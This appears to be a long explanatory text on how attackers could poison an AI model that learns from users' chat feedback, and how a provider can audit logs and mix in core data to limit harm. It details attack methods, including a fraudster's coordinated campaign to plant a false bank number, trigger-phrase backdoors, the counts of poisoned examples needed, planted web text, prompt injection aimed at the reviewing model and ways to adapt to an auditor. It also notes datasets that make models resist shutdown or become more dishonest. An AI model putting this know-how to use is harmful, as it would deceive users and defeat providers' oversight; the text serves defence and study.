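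An attacker might also want the model to reveal private data. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes an experiment that added 100 crafted examples to the training data of GPT-2, a small model, to target one person's social security number. The extraction rate rose as high as 100 per cent. But this attacker could write training examples directly, and the model went through the data 20 times, so the result doesn't show that a chat user could do the same.

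### Poisoning with ratings alone

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested an attacker who can only send prompts and rate the responses. The attacker writes prompts that make the model give sometimes a true answer and sometimes a false one, and gives a thumbs-up only to the false one. The false answer has to appear often enough to be rewarded, but if the model always gave it, training would have little left to change.

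The researchers used KTO to train seven-billion-parameter models, mainly Zephyr. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of preference data. With the poisoned examples, the researchers tried to plant fake financial news, claims about an invented animal, and code that doesn't check a website's security certificate. They then tested the model by making it choose between a sound answer and a poisoned one, and by asking it an open question.

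| What the attacker planted | Poisoned option chosen | Poisoned content in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 5% before, 51–65% after | Rare |
| Fake financial news | 34% before, 81% after | Rare |
| Insecure code | 53% after | 60% after |

The false facts had little effect on open-ended answers. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned, the model answered from what it had learned before. In a preliminary experiment where 5,000 of 10,000 examples were poisoned, false claims appeared in 16 per cent of answers. These results are more relevant to a provider than the forced-choice results, since people usually ask an assistant open questions.

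The result for insecure code was different. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new fact that contradicts what it has learned. The fraudster's phone number falls between these two cases, because the model has learned that banks have phone numbers but may not be able to reproduce the digits. The experiments don't show how well his attack would work.

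The effect was also much smaller with DPO. Hillel and colleagues report 11 per cent for forced choices (this may be a level or an increase) and 5 per cent for open-ended answers. They call this comparable to KTO, but it is far below KTO's 51 to 65 per cent. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) suggests a reason. In its DPO experiments, models learned to prefer the attacker's answer in nearly all the poisoned pairs they trained on, but this carried over only partly to new prompts, and a model that ranks an answer first may still be unlikely to write it.

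The researchers also tested an attacker who could write training examples directly and pair the plain question with the false answer. The model then chose the false claim in 97 per cent of forced choices and gave it in 93 per cent of open-ended answers. So an ordinary user's attack is much weaker partly because his contrived prompt stays in the training example.

A provider can remove this protection by accident. If it makes a training example from a conversation log by pairing the user's first message with the corrected answer, the fraudster's conversation becomes a plain question about the bank's number, answered with the fraudster's number. In the experiment, only the attacker with direct access could create this kind of example.

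General tests of ability are unlikely to reveal poisoning. In the direct-access experiment, Zephyr's score on a short test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2 to 62.9 per cent. *PoisonForge* (2026) reports similar results for 12 open-weight models trained with 1 per cent poisoned data, whose scores on three standard tests moved by an average of one percentage point.

### Why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share

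Suppose the fraudster holds one conversation from each of his 200 accounts, and the invented provider's strict judge accepts 60 per cent of them, the same rate as for real successes. He then supplies 120 of the month's 223,200 lessons, or 0.05 per cent.

But most of those lessons have nothing to do with the bank. When a model learns by imitation, its loss is lowest if the probability it gives each answer to a question matches how often that answer follows the question in the training data. Lessons about cooking or tax law therefore barely affect how the model answers questions about the bank.

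The provider's selection process makes the problem worse. Say 5,000 real customers also ask for the bank's number that month and get the right one. Nearly all of them take it and leave without a word, so only 30 of these conversations become lessons. The fraudster then supplies 120 of the 150 lessons on this question, and training pushes the model towards giving his number 80 per cent of the time. (These figures are invented, and a short training run might stop well before that point.)

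Other users' data does even less to counteract a backdoor. If nobody else uses the trigger phrase, every training example that contains it is poisoned, however much other data there is. The attacker then mainly needs enough examples for the model to learn to associate the phrase with the attacker's chosen behavior.

The main evidence for this comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using more text for the larger ones. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training text in which gibberish followed a trigger phrase, and checked whether the finished model wrote gibberish after the trigger.

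The attack worked on every size of model with 250 documents and failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016 per cent for the largest. The attack worked about equally well even though the share fell by a factor of more than 20.

Souly and colleagues also ran fine-tuning experiments, which are closer to a monthly update. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger phrase followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about as well with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned their own copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

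Hillel and colleagues found something similar with ratings. After training on 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, the model chose the fake financial news 73 per cent of the time in another forced-choice test, compared with 34 per cent without any poison. They suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, and that the clean ones don't cancel this effect because they mostly push in unrelated directions.

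### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

More clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) had a model write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael, while secretly instructing it to answer in German. The lists contained no German words. Qwen3-8B still answered Michael in English after it was fine-tuned on these lists. When 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users were added to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered Michael in German 72 per cent of the time and never answered anyone else in German.

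In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the task of continuing a list. The model can therefore connect the hidden influence with the task and ignore the name. The clean lists involve the same task without the name or the influence, so they make the name stand out as the relevant difference. Clarke and colleagues describe this with a simple formula:

L = 1 / ( 1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q × n꜀) )

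L is how strongly the planted behaviour appears when the trigger is present, from 0 to 1. nₚ and n꜀ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q is how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c describe how hard it is to train the model to connect the behaviour with the task and with the trigger, respectively.

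With the researchers' illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is 0.03 for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 0.76 when 100,000 closely matching clean examples are added. With only 100 poisoned examples, L can't exceed 0.06 however much clean data there is. The formula therefore explains why the attacker needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, but not the researchers' finding that a very large number can work without clean data.

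In the experiments, the minimum was about 500 examples for Qwen3-8B and a few thousand for a smaller Gemma model. Too much clean data weakened the effect again once many training steps included no poisoned examples.

These models were small, and a chat user couldn't secretly instruct the assistant that writes the training data. But the result suggests that testing suspicious conversations separately could miss an attack. A trial model trained only on those conversations might behave normally, even if they could create a backdoor once the provider mixes them with ordinary ones.

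### What carries over to chat logs

Large amounts of unrelated data give little protection, and this is the finding that carries over best to training on user conversations. The figure of 250 documents does not apply there, because those documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the attacker wrote every word of them, and the model only had to learn to produce gibberish. Anthropic, which took part in the research, limits the result to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour.

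More complicated behaviour can take far more examples to teach. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), a model learned a fixed response to a fixed phrase from fewer than 900 examples, while a more complex hidden behaviour took about 60,000.

The poisoned share of the training data can matter too. According to Clarke and colleagues, earlier research on human preference data found that an attacker needed to poison at least about 5 per cent of the data to create a backdoor that worked on all kinds of requests. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) reports that the general damage from a given share of bad text depends on the model's size and how far its training has progressed. A provider therefore can't use any single count or percentage as a safe limit.

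It's also uncertain how long the poison lasts. Souly and colleagues found in experiments that further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor, and that backdoors from pretraining didn't survive later fine-tuning. They say they haven't demonstrated a complete attack on a model that goes through realistic later training. But training on chats comes late in a model's development, and an attacker can send new poisoned chats every month.

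### Campaigns, planted text and trolls

A coordinated campaign is the most direct way to get many poisoned lessons into the training data. To get 500 lessons past the strict judge, the fraudster would need about 833 conversations, or roughly four from each of his 200 accounts. A script could produce these, and they would be a tiny fraction of the provider's 10 million conversations a month.

Attackers can gain more control if they play both sides of a conversation. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) considers two colluding participants in a data-collection project, one acting as the user and the other as the expert. In an ordinary chat, the model plays the expert, so this attack isn't possible. It could work if a company also trains on chats that its human support staff have taken over, because an attacker might get a job on the support team.

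An outsider can also poison the logs without an account. If someone plants a false claim on a web page and the assistant reads the page, the claim may appear in its answer to an honest user. If that user says thanks, the answer may become a training example. Limiting how much each account can contribute doesn't help much, since many unconnected users may get answers based on the same page.

Planting the claim doesn't take much text. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) reports tests on three systems that search the web and write reports. Planted texts of about 13 words led the systems to mention the planted content in 20 to 51 per cent of cases, depending on the system and on where the text appeared. Moderators of forums about medical supplements have said people are already attempting such attacks. These attacks target the systems' answers, but the answers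 are also logged and could then be used as training data.

Planted text can also influence a model through pretraining. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) tested this by adding biased public discussions to the training data of small models. When these discussions made up 0.1 per cent of the text, a model with 65 million parameters preferred the promoted answer 73.9 per cent of the time, compared with 55.3 per cent without them. After the models were trained to follow instructions, about 40 per cent of the effect remained in the smallest model and less than 15 per cent in the two largest, which had 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters. What a model learns from users' chats may not fade in the same way, because it learns from them during or after instruction training.

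Trolls may just want to see the model say something offensive, with no plan for its next version. The best-known case is Tay, an experimental chatbot that Microsoft released on Wednesday 23 March 2016. By Friday, the company's head of research, Peter Lee, was apologising for its offensive tweets (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

The evidence that users poisoned Tay is weak, though people often cite Tay as an example. According to PCWorld, Lee didn't explain how the attack worked. A chatbot can repeat a phrase without any change to its weights, so the tweets alone don't show that Tay learned anything, though many people believed it learned the phrases users told it to repeat.

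Trolls can affect an update even if they don't intend to change the model. Liu and colleagues found that some users praised rule-breaking answers, and a provider that trains on praise could reinforce those answers.

### Whether it has happened

There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone poisoning a commercial model through chat feedback. Hillel and colleagues attacked open-weight models in a laboratory, and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test. *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on backdoors and hidden loyalties in AI systems, describes feedback manipulation as a possible attack. User ratings probably contributed to the sycophancy of a GPT-4o update, but OpenAI did not attribute it to an attack.

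The lack of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that nobody has succeeded. A customer who got the fraudster's number from an assistant couldn't tell whether it came from poisoned weights, a planted web page or an ordinary mistake. The provider could look for the number in the lessons used to train that version of the model, but only if it had kept them and someone had reported the problem.

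## Screening the logs with an auditor

Since a planted lesson can look like a success, the auditor has to check who sent it, what it has in common with other lessons, and what else the model might learn from it. The auditor consists of several checks. The provider first runs the ones that use few resources on every lesson, which leaves fewer lessons for the resource-intensive ones.

### Accounts and user histories

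The first check compares the accounts behind the lessons by age, payment details, devices, networks and the share of their activity that consists of feedback, without using the text of the conversations. It easily finds, for example, two hundred new accounts that do little except correct one bank's phone number. Old accounts that an attacker has bought or stolen look normal, and so do the accounts of honest users who got their answers from a planted web page.

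The provider also limits how many lessons one account can supply. A cap of three a month excludes few lessons from ordinary users, since most supply one or none, and it stops an attacker with 20 accounts from supplying hundreds. The cap would hardly affect the fraudster's larger campaign, in which 200 accounts supplied 500 lessons, an average of 2.5 each.

A user's other messages can also help with screening. The main published precedent comes from Meta and is dated, because its models were much weaker than today's. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) introduced SafetyMix, a test in which a small classifier learned to recognise unsafe messages from labels that simulated users supplied. The classifier trained on 200 messages, about ten from each user. Half came from "helpers", who labelled everything correctly, and half from "trolls",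 who usually gave the wrong label 80 per cent of the time.

To find the trolls, the researchers split the messages into parts, trained a classifier on all the parts but one, and compared its predictions with the users' labels in the remaining part. They then removed the examples where the label differed from the prediction, or all the examples from users whose labels differed too often, or both. The table shows how often the final classifier was wrong.

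| Filter | No trolls | Ordinary trolls | "Gaslight" trolls |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 31% | 21% |
| Remove suspicious examples | 5% | 19% | 31% |
| Remove suspicious users | 6% | 23% | 38% |
| Remove both | 5% | 12% | 28% |
| Perfect knowledge of the bad examples | 4% | 8% | 5% |

The combined filter worked better than the others against ordinary trolls. It removed 83 per cent of the bad examples, though only 54 per cent of what it removed was bad.

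All three filters did more harm than good against gaslight trolls, who sent only subtly unsafe messages and labelled them all as safe. Ju and colleagues suggest that the classifier could not learn the right answer because the data contained no correctly labelled messages of that kind. The fraudster has a similar advantage. If he supplies 120 of the 150 lessons about a bank's phone number, a model that checks one of his lessons after training on the rest will probably agree with him.

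### BlenderBot 3x

Meta then applied these ideas to a public chatbot. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes a research model that was to improve from its conversations in successive large batches, with no updates during use. Meta released it to adults in the United States in August 2022, and the deployment produced more than 353,000 conversations. In *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) trained its successor, BlenderBot 3x, on data from this deployment.

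About 30 per cent of the participants held adversarial conversations, in which a safety classifier flagged more than 5 per cent of the messages. Paid reviewers rated 75 per cent of people's messages in ordinary conversations as good, compared with 45 per cent in adversarial ones.

The researchers trained a second model to label each of the chatbot's replies as good or bad, rather than training the chatbot directly on users' ratings. They also checked the replies with an updated safety classifier and threw out good-rated replies from users who had written unsafe messages. Then they trained the chatbot to make the good replies more likely and the bad ones less likely. After three rounds, paid reviewers rated 94.4 per cent of its replies as good, up from 85.3 per cent. In public use, people liked 3.47 per cent of the new model's replies, compared with 2.12 per cent before, though this figure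 comes from only 957 conversations.

Filtering out unreliable users improved the labelling model only slightly. The model agreed with careful human labels 80.7 per cent of the time when trained on about 94,000 ratings from the public. Removing unreliable users' ratings raised this to 82.0 per cent. Training instead on about 23,000 labels from paid reviewers raised it to 88.8 per cent. A provider with a limited budget may therefore gain more from a modest number of checked labels than from a better filter for public ratings.

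The share of hostile users also changed with publicity. A small trial before the launch attracted far fewer adversarial conversations than the public release, which came with press coverage and arguments about Meta. A threshold chosen during a quiet month may fail when the product is in the news.

### Looking for coordinated lessons

Next, software removes exact copies and turns each remaining lesson into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups lessons with similar embeddings. A group is suspicious if its lessons arrived in a burst, came mostly from new accounts, or share an unusual string such as a phone number. It is also suspicious if its lessons contradict one another, for example by giving two different phone numbers for the same bank.

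This grouping can miss a backdoor, because an attacker can attach the same trigger phrase to questions about cooking, law and football. A search for rare phrases that appear in unrelated lessons might find the trigger, unless it is an ordinary word.

A tax deadline or a faulty software release can produce thousands of similar complaints from honest users in a day, so the provider should examine a suspicious group of conversations more closely before discarding any of them.

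### Reading the text

Small, fast classifiers can look for abuse, dangerous instructions and private details left after the earlier cleaning. A language model can then review the lessons against a written policy. The invented provider's policy might reject a lesson if the user dictated the wording of the answer, if the answer sends people to a phone number or website that only the user supplied, or if the code turns off a security check for no stated reason. The rule about dictated wording would catch the contrived prompts that Hillel and colleagues used. The reviewer should name the rule behind each rejection so that people can check the decision.

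A reviewer that sees one lesson at a time can't notice what the lessons teach together. In an interview with Qureshi on the 80,000 Hours Podcast in mid-2026, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on trivial facts, such as a person's favourite soup or composer. The facts matched Adolf Hitler's tastes, and after training the model began to identify as him. According to the programme's description, the data would have passed even a very thorough safety audit.

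Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues used automated search to produce thousands of such cases in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026). Their collection has 6,575 datasets of about 150 examples each, and many of them look like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet a model trained on it apologizes repeatedly when criticized.

The researchers then asked machine-learning experts to read some of the datasets and pick which of eight behaviours each would cause. Many datasets caused several behaviours, so random guesses would have been right half the time. The experts were right in 63 per cent of trials and a leading language model in 86 per cent. The model often answered "resisting shutdown", which two thirds of the datasets caused. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the experts were right 21 per cent of the time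 and the model 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. A provider should therefore give whole groups of lessons to a strong model as well as to people, but it shouldn't expect either to catch everything.

Such side effects don't require an attacker. Ye and colleagues mention that data meant to teach business skills made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest.

### Checking new claims

The provider can find out that the fraudster's number is false without knowing anything about the fraudster. For each lesson, a model lists the checkable claims that came from the user, such as phone numbers, prices and dates. Software looks them up in sources the provider trusts, such as the bank's website or an official register. One search result isn't enough, since attackers also plant web pages. If the provider can't confirm a claim, it can remove the claim or drop the lesson.

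The provider could go further and train on no phone numbers at all. It could instead teach the assistant to look up the number on the bank's website, which also works after the number changes.

This check misses bad habits that involve no factual claim, such as writing insecure code. It can also reject a true correction if the reference works are out of date, as when a user reports last week's change in a tax rule.

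### Traits that nobody can see in the text

Some traits can pass from one model to another through data that shows no sign of them. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. In their experiments, a model with a preference, such as a fondness for one animal, wrote unrelated material such as lists of numbers. Another model trained on those lists sometimes picked up the same preference, although the lists never mentioned it.

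It is unclear how much this effect matters for chat logs. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) cites evidence that it is fragile and disappears when the hidden instructions differ between training and testing. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, which would leave a provider that trains adapters exposed. In practice, the effect may be most likely to come from conversations in which a user has given the assistant a lasting personality, since the assistant's answers on other subjects could carry traces of that personality. The provider can exclude those conversations or study them separately. In any case, it can't rely only on reading the text to screen the logs.

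An alternative is to estimate how a lesson would change the model. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits such as sycophancy. They are based on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. The vector for a trait is

v = average activations for answers with the trait − average activations for answers without it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a developer can use such a vector to screen data. Software compares the activations for the answer in a lesson with those for the answer the model would have given itself:

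score = (activations for the lesson's answer − activations for the model's own answer) · v / |v|

The dot product multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the results. A high score means the lesson's answer shows more of the trait than the model's own answer, so training on it would probably strengthen the trait. These scores can reveal problems that reviewers miss when they only read the text.

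*DataShield* (2026) applies a similar method to a model's tendency to comply with requests. It scored ordinary, harmless-looking instruction data. After training on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct complied with harmful requests much more often, while training on the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples left its safety intact. *SAFER* (2025) instead looks for interpretable features in a reward model's activations and uses them to find doubtful preference labels.

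Persona vectors can only detect traits that someone thought to measure, so they can't catch an error such as a false phone number. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the vectors form early in pretraining and still work after the model has been trained as an assistant, so a provider may be able to reuse them for many updates.

Influence methods start from a behaviour and look for the lessons that would cause it. Let g be the gradient of the loss for a lesson, and h the gradient of the loss for an example of the unwanted behaviour. One training step on the lesson changes the weights by −η × g, where η is the learning rate. The loss for the unwanted behaviour then changes by about

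−η × (g · h)

If g · h is positive, that loss falls and the behaviour becomes more likely. More elaborate versions also correct for the curvature of the loss around the current weights.

Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested three influence methods on subliminal preferences for animals, using models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One of the best results was for a hidden preference for dogs in the 3-billion-parameter model. Training on the 30 per cent of examples that the most elaborate method ranked highest produced as strong a preference as training on the full dataset, while training on only the lowest-ranked examples added no preference. The method worked less well for elephants, and in the largest model it could hardly separate the responsible examples from the others for any animal except dogs. Weckbecker and colleagues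 found no consistent explanation for these differences. Influence methods also require the auditor to suspect the right behaviour in advance.

### Training a trial model

The most direct way to learn what a suspicious group of lessons teaches is to train on it. The provider trains one trial adapter on, say, 2,000 suspicious lessons and 20,000 ordinary ones, and another on 22,000 ordinary lessons. It then compares the two models and discards both adapters. The ordinary lessons are necessary because clean data can bring out a backdoor, as Clarke and colleagues found. The provider should repeat the trial several times, since some of the side effects Ye and colleagues found didn't reappear when they retrained a model on the same data.

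*SCOUT* (2025) similarly uses a temporary model. It trains a small classifier on part of the data, finds words with an unusually strong effect on the classifier's decisions, removes the suspicious examples and discards the classifier. These steps added 19 to 32 per cent to the time of a single fine-tuning run.

The trial doesn't have to test every subject. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) trained models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers on one subject and measured how often they did so on others. When training changed all the weights, the two rates often followed a simple relationship:

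probit(rate on other subjects) = a + b × probit(rate on the trained subject)

The probit converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve: 50 per cent becomes 0 and 16 per cent becomes about −1. With invented values of a = −1 and b = 1, a model that gives unsafe answers to 50 per cent of medical questions would give them to about 16 per cent of questions on another subject. If a model behaves badly on the subject of a suspicious group, a provider could therefore treat this as a warning about its behaviour on other subjects.

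Developers can also compare the trial model's activations with those of the model before training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that this comparison can reveal what narrow training was about. Ordinary tests may also hint at a backdoor. According to *ToxScreen* (2026), some models with backdoors score very differently on tests of truthfulness and become easier to talk out of their safety rules.

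But a trial can miss a hidden trait completely. *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested an auditor that didn't know what to look for and could only compare a finished model with clean ones. When the hidden trait was a preference for certain words, the auditor detected it almost perfectly, scoring at least 0.996 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. But it could neither detect nor block a hidden behaviour stored elsewhere in the network.

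### How well these defences work

The evidence on filtering is mixed. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that filtering by quality can remove most poisoned data. But *SafeTune* (2026) reports that, in experiments with models that write code for chip designs, cleaning the training data alone lowered the success rate of backdoor attacks only from 94 to 91 per cent for one model and from 96 to 94 per cent for another. Removing most of the poisoned data may not be enough if the attack needs only a few examples.

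Other defences change the training examples or the training method. *Be Kind, Rewrite* (2026) proposes rewriting examples to remove the poison. This should help against trigger phrases, but Weckbecker and colleagues cite studies in which hidden traits survived paraphrasing, and even passed through preference labels alone. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO designed to tolerate a limited number of labels reversed by an attacker. Earlier methods for fixed datasets mostly assumed that wrong labels were random, which doesn't fit the fraudster, who chooses them deliberately.

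*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) compares several defences against traits planted in training data. In one of them, inoculation prompting, the developer edits the training examples to include an instruction asking for the unwanted trait. The model can then learn the trait as a response to that instruction, which makes it less likely to show the trait when the instruction is absent. This and other changes to training worked more consistently than removing suspicious words, which was less reliable for broad traits. The developer has to know the trait to write the instruction, so the auditor must find it first.

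### Base rates and human review

Suppose that 1,000 of the invented provider's 223,200 lessons come from an attacker with 20 accounts, and that the auditor catches 90 per cent of planted lessons and wrongly flags 2 per cent of honest ones. The table shows the results with and without a cap of three lessons per account, assuming that the cap removes no honest lessons. (These figures are invented.)

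| | No cap | Cap of three |
|---|---|---|
| Planted lessons before the audit | 1,000 | 60 |
| Planted lessons caught | 900 | 54 |
| Planted lessons left | 100 | 6 |
| Honest lessons flagged | 4,444 | 4,444 |
| Share of flags that are right | 17% | 1% |

Even without the cap, five out of six flags are wrong, because there are 222 honest lessons for every planted one. The cap makes the provider much safer but lowers the share of correct flags, because it leaves fewer planted lessons for the auditor to find. That share is therefore a poor measure of how well the whole system works.

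A hundred remaining lessons could still do damage, since that many were enough to shift the model's choices in the forced-choice tests by Hillel and colleagues. The 90 per cent average may also be misleading. One attacker's lessons tend to resemble one another, so the auditor might catch every lesson in one campaign and none in the next.

One person could review all 5,344 flags in about 178 hours, or roughly a month of work, at two minutes each. To find poison among the unflagged lessons, reviewers should take a few lessons from each group of similar ones, starting with the groups that contain new claims or have grown quickly. Random sampling works badly because, if 100 planted lessons remain among 218,000, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 37 per cent chance of including any.

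With the cap, about 218,000 lessons remain if the provider discards everything the auditor flags. This also discards 2 per cent of the honest lessons, which is a small loss provided they don't all come from the same people.

### Who audits the auditor

The auditor should be separate from the model that learns from the logs. Otherwise, lessons planted in one month's logs could weaken the checks on the next month's logs. Kongsilp froze the model that judged users' reactions for the same reason. The auditor and the learning model should also come from different model families, because models from the same family are likely to make the same mistakes.

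A frozen auditor gradually becomes outdated, however. On labelled data from the BlenderBot 3 deployment, the original safety classifier scored 51 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed problems with false alarms. A version trained on data from the same source scored 98. The test exaggerates the old classifier's weakness, because that classifier had already been blocking unsafe replies during the deployment and the failures left in the data were the ones it had missed, but those were the failures that mattered. The provider should therefore update the auditor on its own schedule, using labels from trained reviewers and never users' ratings.

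Those updates need protection too, because an attacker could plant a backdoor in a safety classifier through its training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an April 2026 study of such backdoors.

Attackers can also adapt to an auditor. When Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with hidden side effects, they used one set of models during the search and different ones for the final scores, because a long search tends to find data that its scoring models misjudge. An attacker who sends new variations every month and watches the next release is running a similar search, slowly. The provider can make this harder by keeping its thresholds secret and using some checks only occasionally.

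A log may also contain text aimed at the reviewing model, such as a claim that the provider has already approved the conversation. This is a form of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model is supposed to process as data. The provider can clearly mark the log as quoted material, give the reviewer no tools, and accept only a fixed set of answers from it. A separate classifier can flag any text that seems to be written for a reviewer. None of these measures is completely reliable, so a language model's approval should never override the cap or a failed fact check.

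To measure the auditor, staff can add test lessons that imitate attacks, and remove them all before training. If the auditor catches 270 of 300, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind is probably between 86 and 93 per cent. The test can't measure how well the auditor would do against attacks the staff didn't think of.

### When filtering silences honest users

An average false-alarm rate can hide a much higher rate for some groups. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 per cent of the provider's honest lessons, or 11,110, come from people who write in a regional dialect, and that the auditor wrongly flags 10 per cent of them. Those lessons account for 1,111 of the 4,444 false alarms. The rate for everyone else is 1.6 per cent, and the overall rate is still 2 per cent. If this happens every month, the model will learn less and less from the dialect writers compared with everyone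 else.

Each check can cause this problem. A classifier trained mainly on standard English may misclassify dialect as abuse or nonsense. A reviewer that compares answers with majority opinion may reject a minority view as manipulation. Checks on accounts may penalise people who share a device or use a library's network. A search for coordinated messages may remove legitimate complaints, such as several hundred disabled users reporting in the same week that an update has made the assistant hard to use with a screen reader.

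Rude users can also give good feedback. Xu and colleagues paid reviewers to check the replies that users had liked. The reviewers agreed with 92 per cent of the likes in ordinary conversations and 81 per cent in adversarial ones, so discarding every like from the adversarial conversations would have lost a lot of honest feedback.

The provider can look for such bias by comparing false-alarm rates across languages, dialects, regions and subjects. It shouldn't guess individual users' ethnicity or beliefs to do this, but it can pay people from different communities to write test conversations and count how many the auditor flags. Where the rate is high, reviewers who know the dialect or subject should decide which lessons to restore. Complaints unsuitable for training should still reach the product team, because the screen-reader users still need the problem fixed.

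## Mixing in core data to prevent forgetting

Training on correct, harmless examples can still make a model worse at other things, because all its abilities use the same weights. We can see how this happens in a model with only two weights.

### How a new lesson damages an old answer

Suppose a toy model has two weights, a and b, that both start at 1. It answers an old question with a + b, where the right answer is 1.9, and a new question with a alone, where the right answer is 2. At the start, it answers the old question with 2, which is nearly right, and the new one with 1, which is far off. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 0.005 on the old question and 0.5 on the new one.

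The gradient of the new question's loss is (−1, 0), so raising a would lower the loss and changing b would do nothing. With a learning rate of 0.1, one training step raises a to 1.1, and the new question's loss falls to 0.405. But the old answer also depends on a, so it moves from 2 to 2.1 and its loss quadruples to 0.02. If the program keeps training on the new question alone, a ends at 2 and the model answers the old question with 3, a loss of 0.605.

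A developer could have predicted this from the gradients. The old question's gradient is (0.1, 0.1), and its dot product with the new question's gradient is −1 × 0.1 + 0 × 0.1 = −0.1. One step therefore changes the old loss by about −0.1 × (−0.1) = +0.01, according to the formula that auditors use to estimate a lesson's influence. The actual rise is 0.015, because the formula leaves out the curvature of the loss. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (Abbes, Subbaraj and colleagues, 2025) explains that a negative dot product means learning one example interferes with the other, and a positive one means it helps. The same rule holds for a model with billions of weights, so a lesson about overtime formulas might improve its arithmetic and damage its French.

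The toy model can learn to answer both questions correctly, with a = 2 and b = −0.1. But the training program can find these values only if it also trains on the old question, because the new question alone does not lead it to change b.

### Adding core data to the loss

A developer can give the program that reason by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = loss on new lessons + λ × loss on core data

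The developer chooses λ. At zero, the core data has no effect on training, and a larger λ protects more of the old learning but allows less of the new. Many developers put lessons and core examples in the same batch, the set of examples used for one training step, and average the loss over all the tokens. If core data makes up a share r of those tokens, the balance is the same as with λ = r/(1 − r). For example, λ is 1/3 when a quarter of the tokens are core data and 1 when half are.

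The loss on core data can be the ordinary one, which rewards the model for predicting the next token of the core text. Alternatively, it can measure how far the model has moved from its old self:

loss on core data = average of KL( π₀(·|h) ‖ π(·|h) )

Here h is a core text up to some point, π₀ is the frozen old model and π is the model in training. For example, the old model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.70 in a core text about Australia, with all other tokens grouped as one alternative. If the update lowers this probability to 0.40, the ordinary loss rises from 0.36 to 0.92, and the divergence rises from 0 to 0.18. If the update raises it to 0.90, the ordinary loss falls to 0.11, but the divergence still rises, to 0.15.

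With the ordinary loss, the model keeps learning from the core text, while the divergence penalty only keeps its predictions close to the old model's. The penalty also preserves the old model's mistakes as strongly as its knowledge, and it requires running a frozen copy of the old model on every core example.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *Forgetting in Language Models*. They pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of general text, then trained it on 10 million tokens of mathematics. The model forgot least with the divergence penalty, and only slightly more with the ordinary loss on core data. Both methods used a strong λ of 10.

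Developers usually scatter the core data through the whole training run. *Unlocking the Power of Rehearsal in Continual Learning* (2025) gives a theoretical proof that replaying old data after the new task can cause less forgetting than mixing it in throughout, when the two tasks are very different. But chat lessons resemble a chat model's earlier training, so a provider has little reason to depart from the usual mixture.

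### Where the core data comes from

| Source | What it preserves | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pretraining data | General knowledge, languages, styles of writing | Access to a huge collection and the right to keep using it | Few conversations and few refusals |
| Original instruction and safety data | Following instructions, tone, refusals | Work to keep it up to date | A small set that the model may memorise |
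| Text generated by the old model | Whatever the old model tends to write | Computing time to generate it | Old mistakes return, and rare skills seldom appear |
| Earlier lessons | What previous updates taught | Storing old logs and screening them again | Old false lessons return |

A company that updates its own model normally has the first two. A company that builds on someone else's open-weight model often has neither, because developers rarely publish their training data.

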